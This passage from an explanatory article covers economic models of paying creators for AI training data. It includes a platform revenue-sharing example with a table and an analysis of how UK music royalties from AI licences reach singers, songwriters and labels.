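Once the platform has to share 30% of its AI revenue equally between the creators, the weaker one receives about $7,600 for her data and no longer needs customers. The platform can then raise the price of human pictures to $62.50. Nobody buys the weaker creator's pictures at that price, because they are worth at most $40, and most of the stronger creator's customers switch to the AI as well.

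| Result for 1,000 customers | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Value to customers beyond what they paid | $6,200 | $300 |
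| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |

Payment does not make the AI better or cheaper. Customers switch to it because human work costs more. The total gain to everyone still rises by about 5%, because more people get a picture that fits their taste. In this example the platform would not choose to pay creators, but it would earn more by doing so if staying on the platform cost them twice as much.

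Luo and colleagues also compare ways of dividing the creators' share. Paying in proportion to quality moves about $2,100 from the weaker creator to the stronger one without changing prices or sales. A creator whose work adds little to the AI may earn too little to stay if she is paid by contribution, whereas equal shares can cover her costs even when her contribution is close to zero.

An imperfect AI would still displace the weaker creator. If prompting took some effort, the platform would lower the AI's price to compensate. In this example, the weaker creator would make sales again only if that effort reduced the $55 value of an AI picture by about $36.

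The result assumes that one company sells both the human work and the AI's, that it sets a single price for all human pictures, and that its AI can't earn anything without the creators' data. A stock-picture site that trains its own generator comes close to meeting these assumptions. A developer that doesn't sell human work, such as a chatbot company that pays novelists, can't raise the price of that work. If the platform had bought permanent rights to the pictures, it would have less reason to protect the weaker creator's sales even without payment.

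The creators also do well in the example because they receive 30% of the AI revenue. At the same prices, the weaker one would need about 2% to cover her costs. A 1% levy would pay her about $250, half of what she needs. The model doesn't include the creation of new work either, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether people would keep making pictures mainly to supply training data.

### What reaches the singer and the songwriter

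Under most of these rules, the money for a signed artist's work goes first to a company. The Intellectual Property Office's researchers estimated how Britain's income from music sales, downloads and streams was split in 2019. On the recording side, featured artists and studio producers received about £205 million (23%) and record companies about £670 million. On the composition side, writers received about £150 million (75%) and publishers about £50 million. The estimates rely on average royalty rates, and individual contracts vary widely.

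Suppose the $2 from the levy covers both copyrights in our ballad, and the fund gives four-fifths to the recording, as streaming does. The recording earns $1.60, of which the singer and producer get about 37 cents and the label keeps the rest. The composition earns 40 cents, of which the songwriter gets 30 cents. Together, the people who made the ballad receive about 67 cents of the $2.

A musician who releases her own recordings would keep the $1.60, minus any distributor's cut. Just over half of the musicians in the office's survey usually self-release. Musicians signed to major labels still earned more from music in 2019, with a median of £51,816 compared to £12,944 for self-releasing artists. Labels invest in the artists they sign, but they also increasingly sign people who are already established, so the gap doesn't measure how much a contract adds to an artist's earnings.

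Labels justify their share of streaming income by what they spend on finding and marketing artists and by the risk that a new artist fails. The CMA found that neither labels nor streaming services were likely to be making significant excess profits that they could share with creators, according to SCL's *CMA will take no further action in music streaming market investigation*. The labels' argument is weaker for AI licences on old recordings, because they have already paid for the recordings and training on them needs no advertising. Labels can reply that the licence income is part of the return on that earlier investment.

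Creators can rarely check how a company divides the money from an AI deal. The partnership between Symphonic and Sureel asks each client to opt in, but Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming* points out that the partnership's announcement gave no payment rate or audit procedure and did not say whether either company takes a commission. If each kept 20%, which is what several distributors charge on Content ID revenue, the owner would receive $64 of every $100 from an AI developer. If the owner were a label, it would then pay the artist according to their contract. The HarperCollins authors, by contrast, knew both the fee and their half of it before deciding whether to take part.

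A law could also give creators a share that doesn't depend on their contracts. British performers already have a right to payment, called equitable remuneration, when radio stations play their recordings, and campaigners want to extend it to streaming. Open Future's levy would guarantee part of the money to authors and performers. If performers were guaranteed half of the ballad's $1.60, they would get 80 cents, about twice what the singer and producer would receive under average contract terms.
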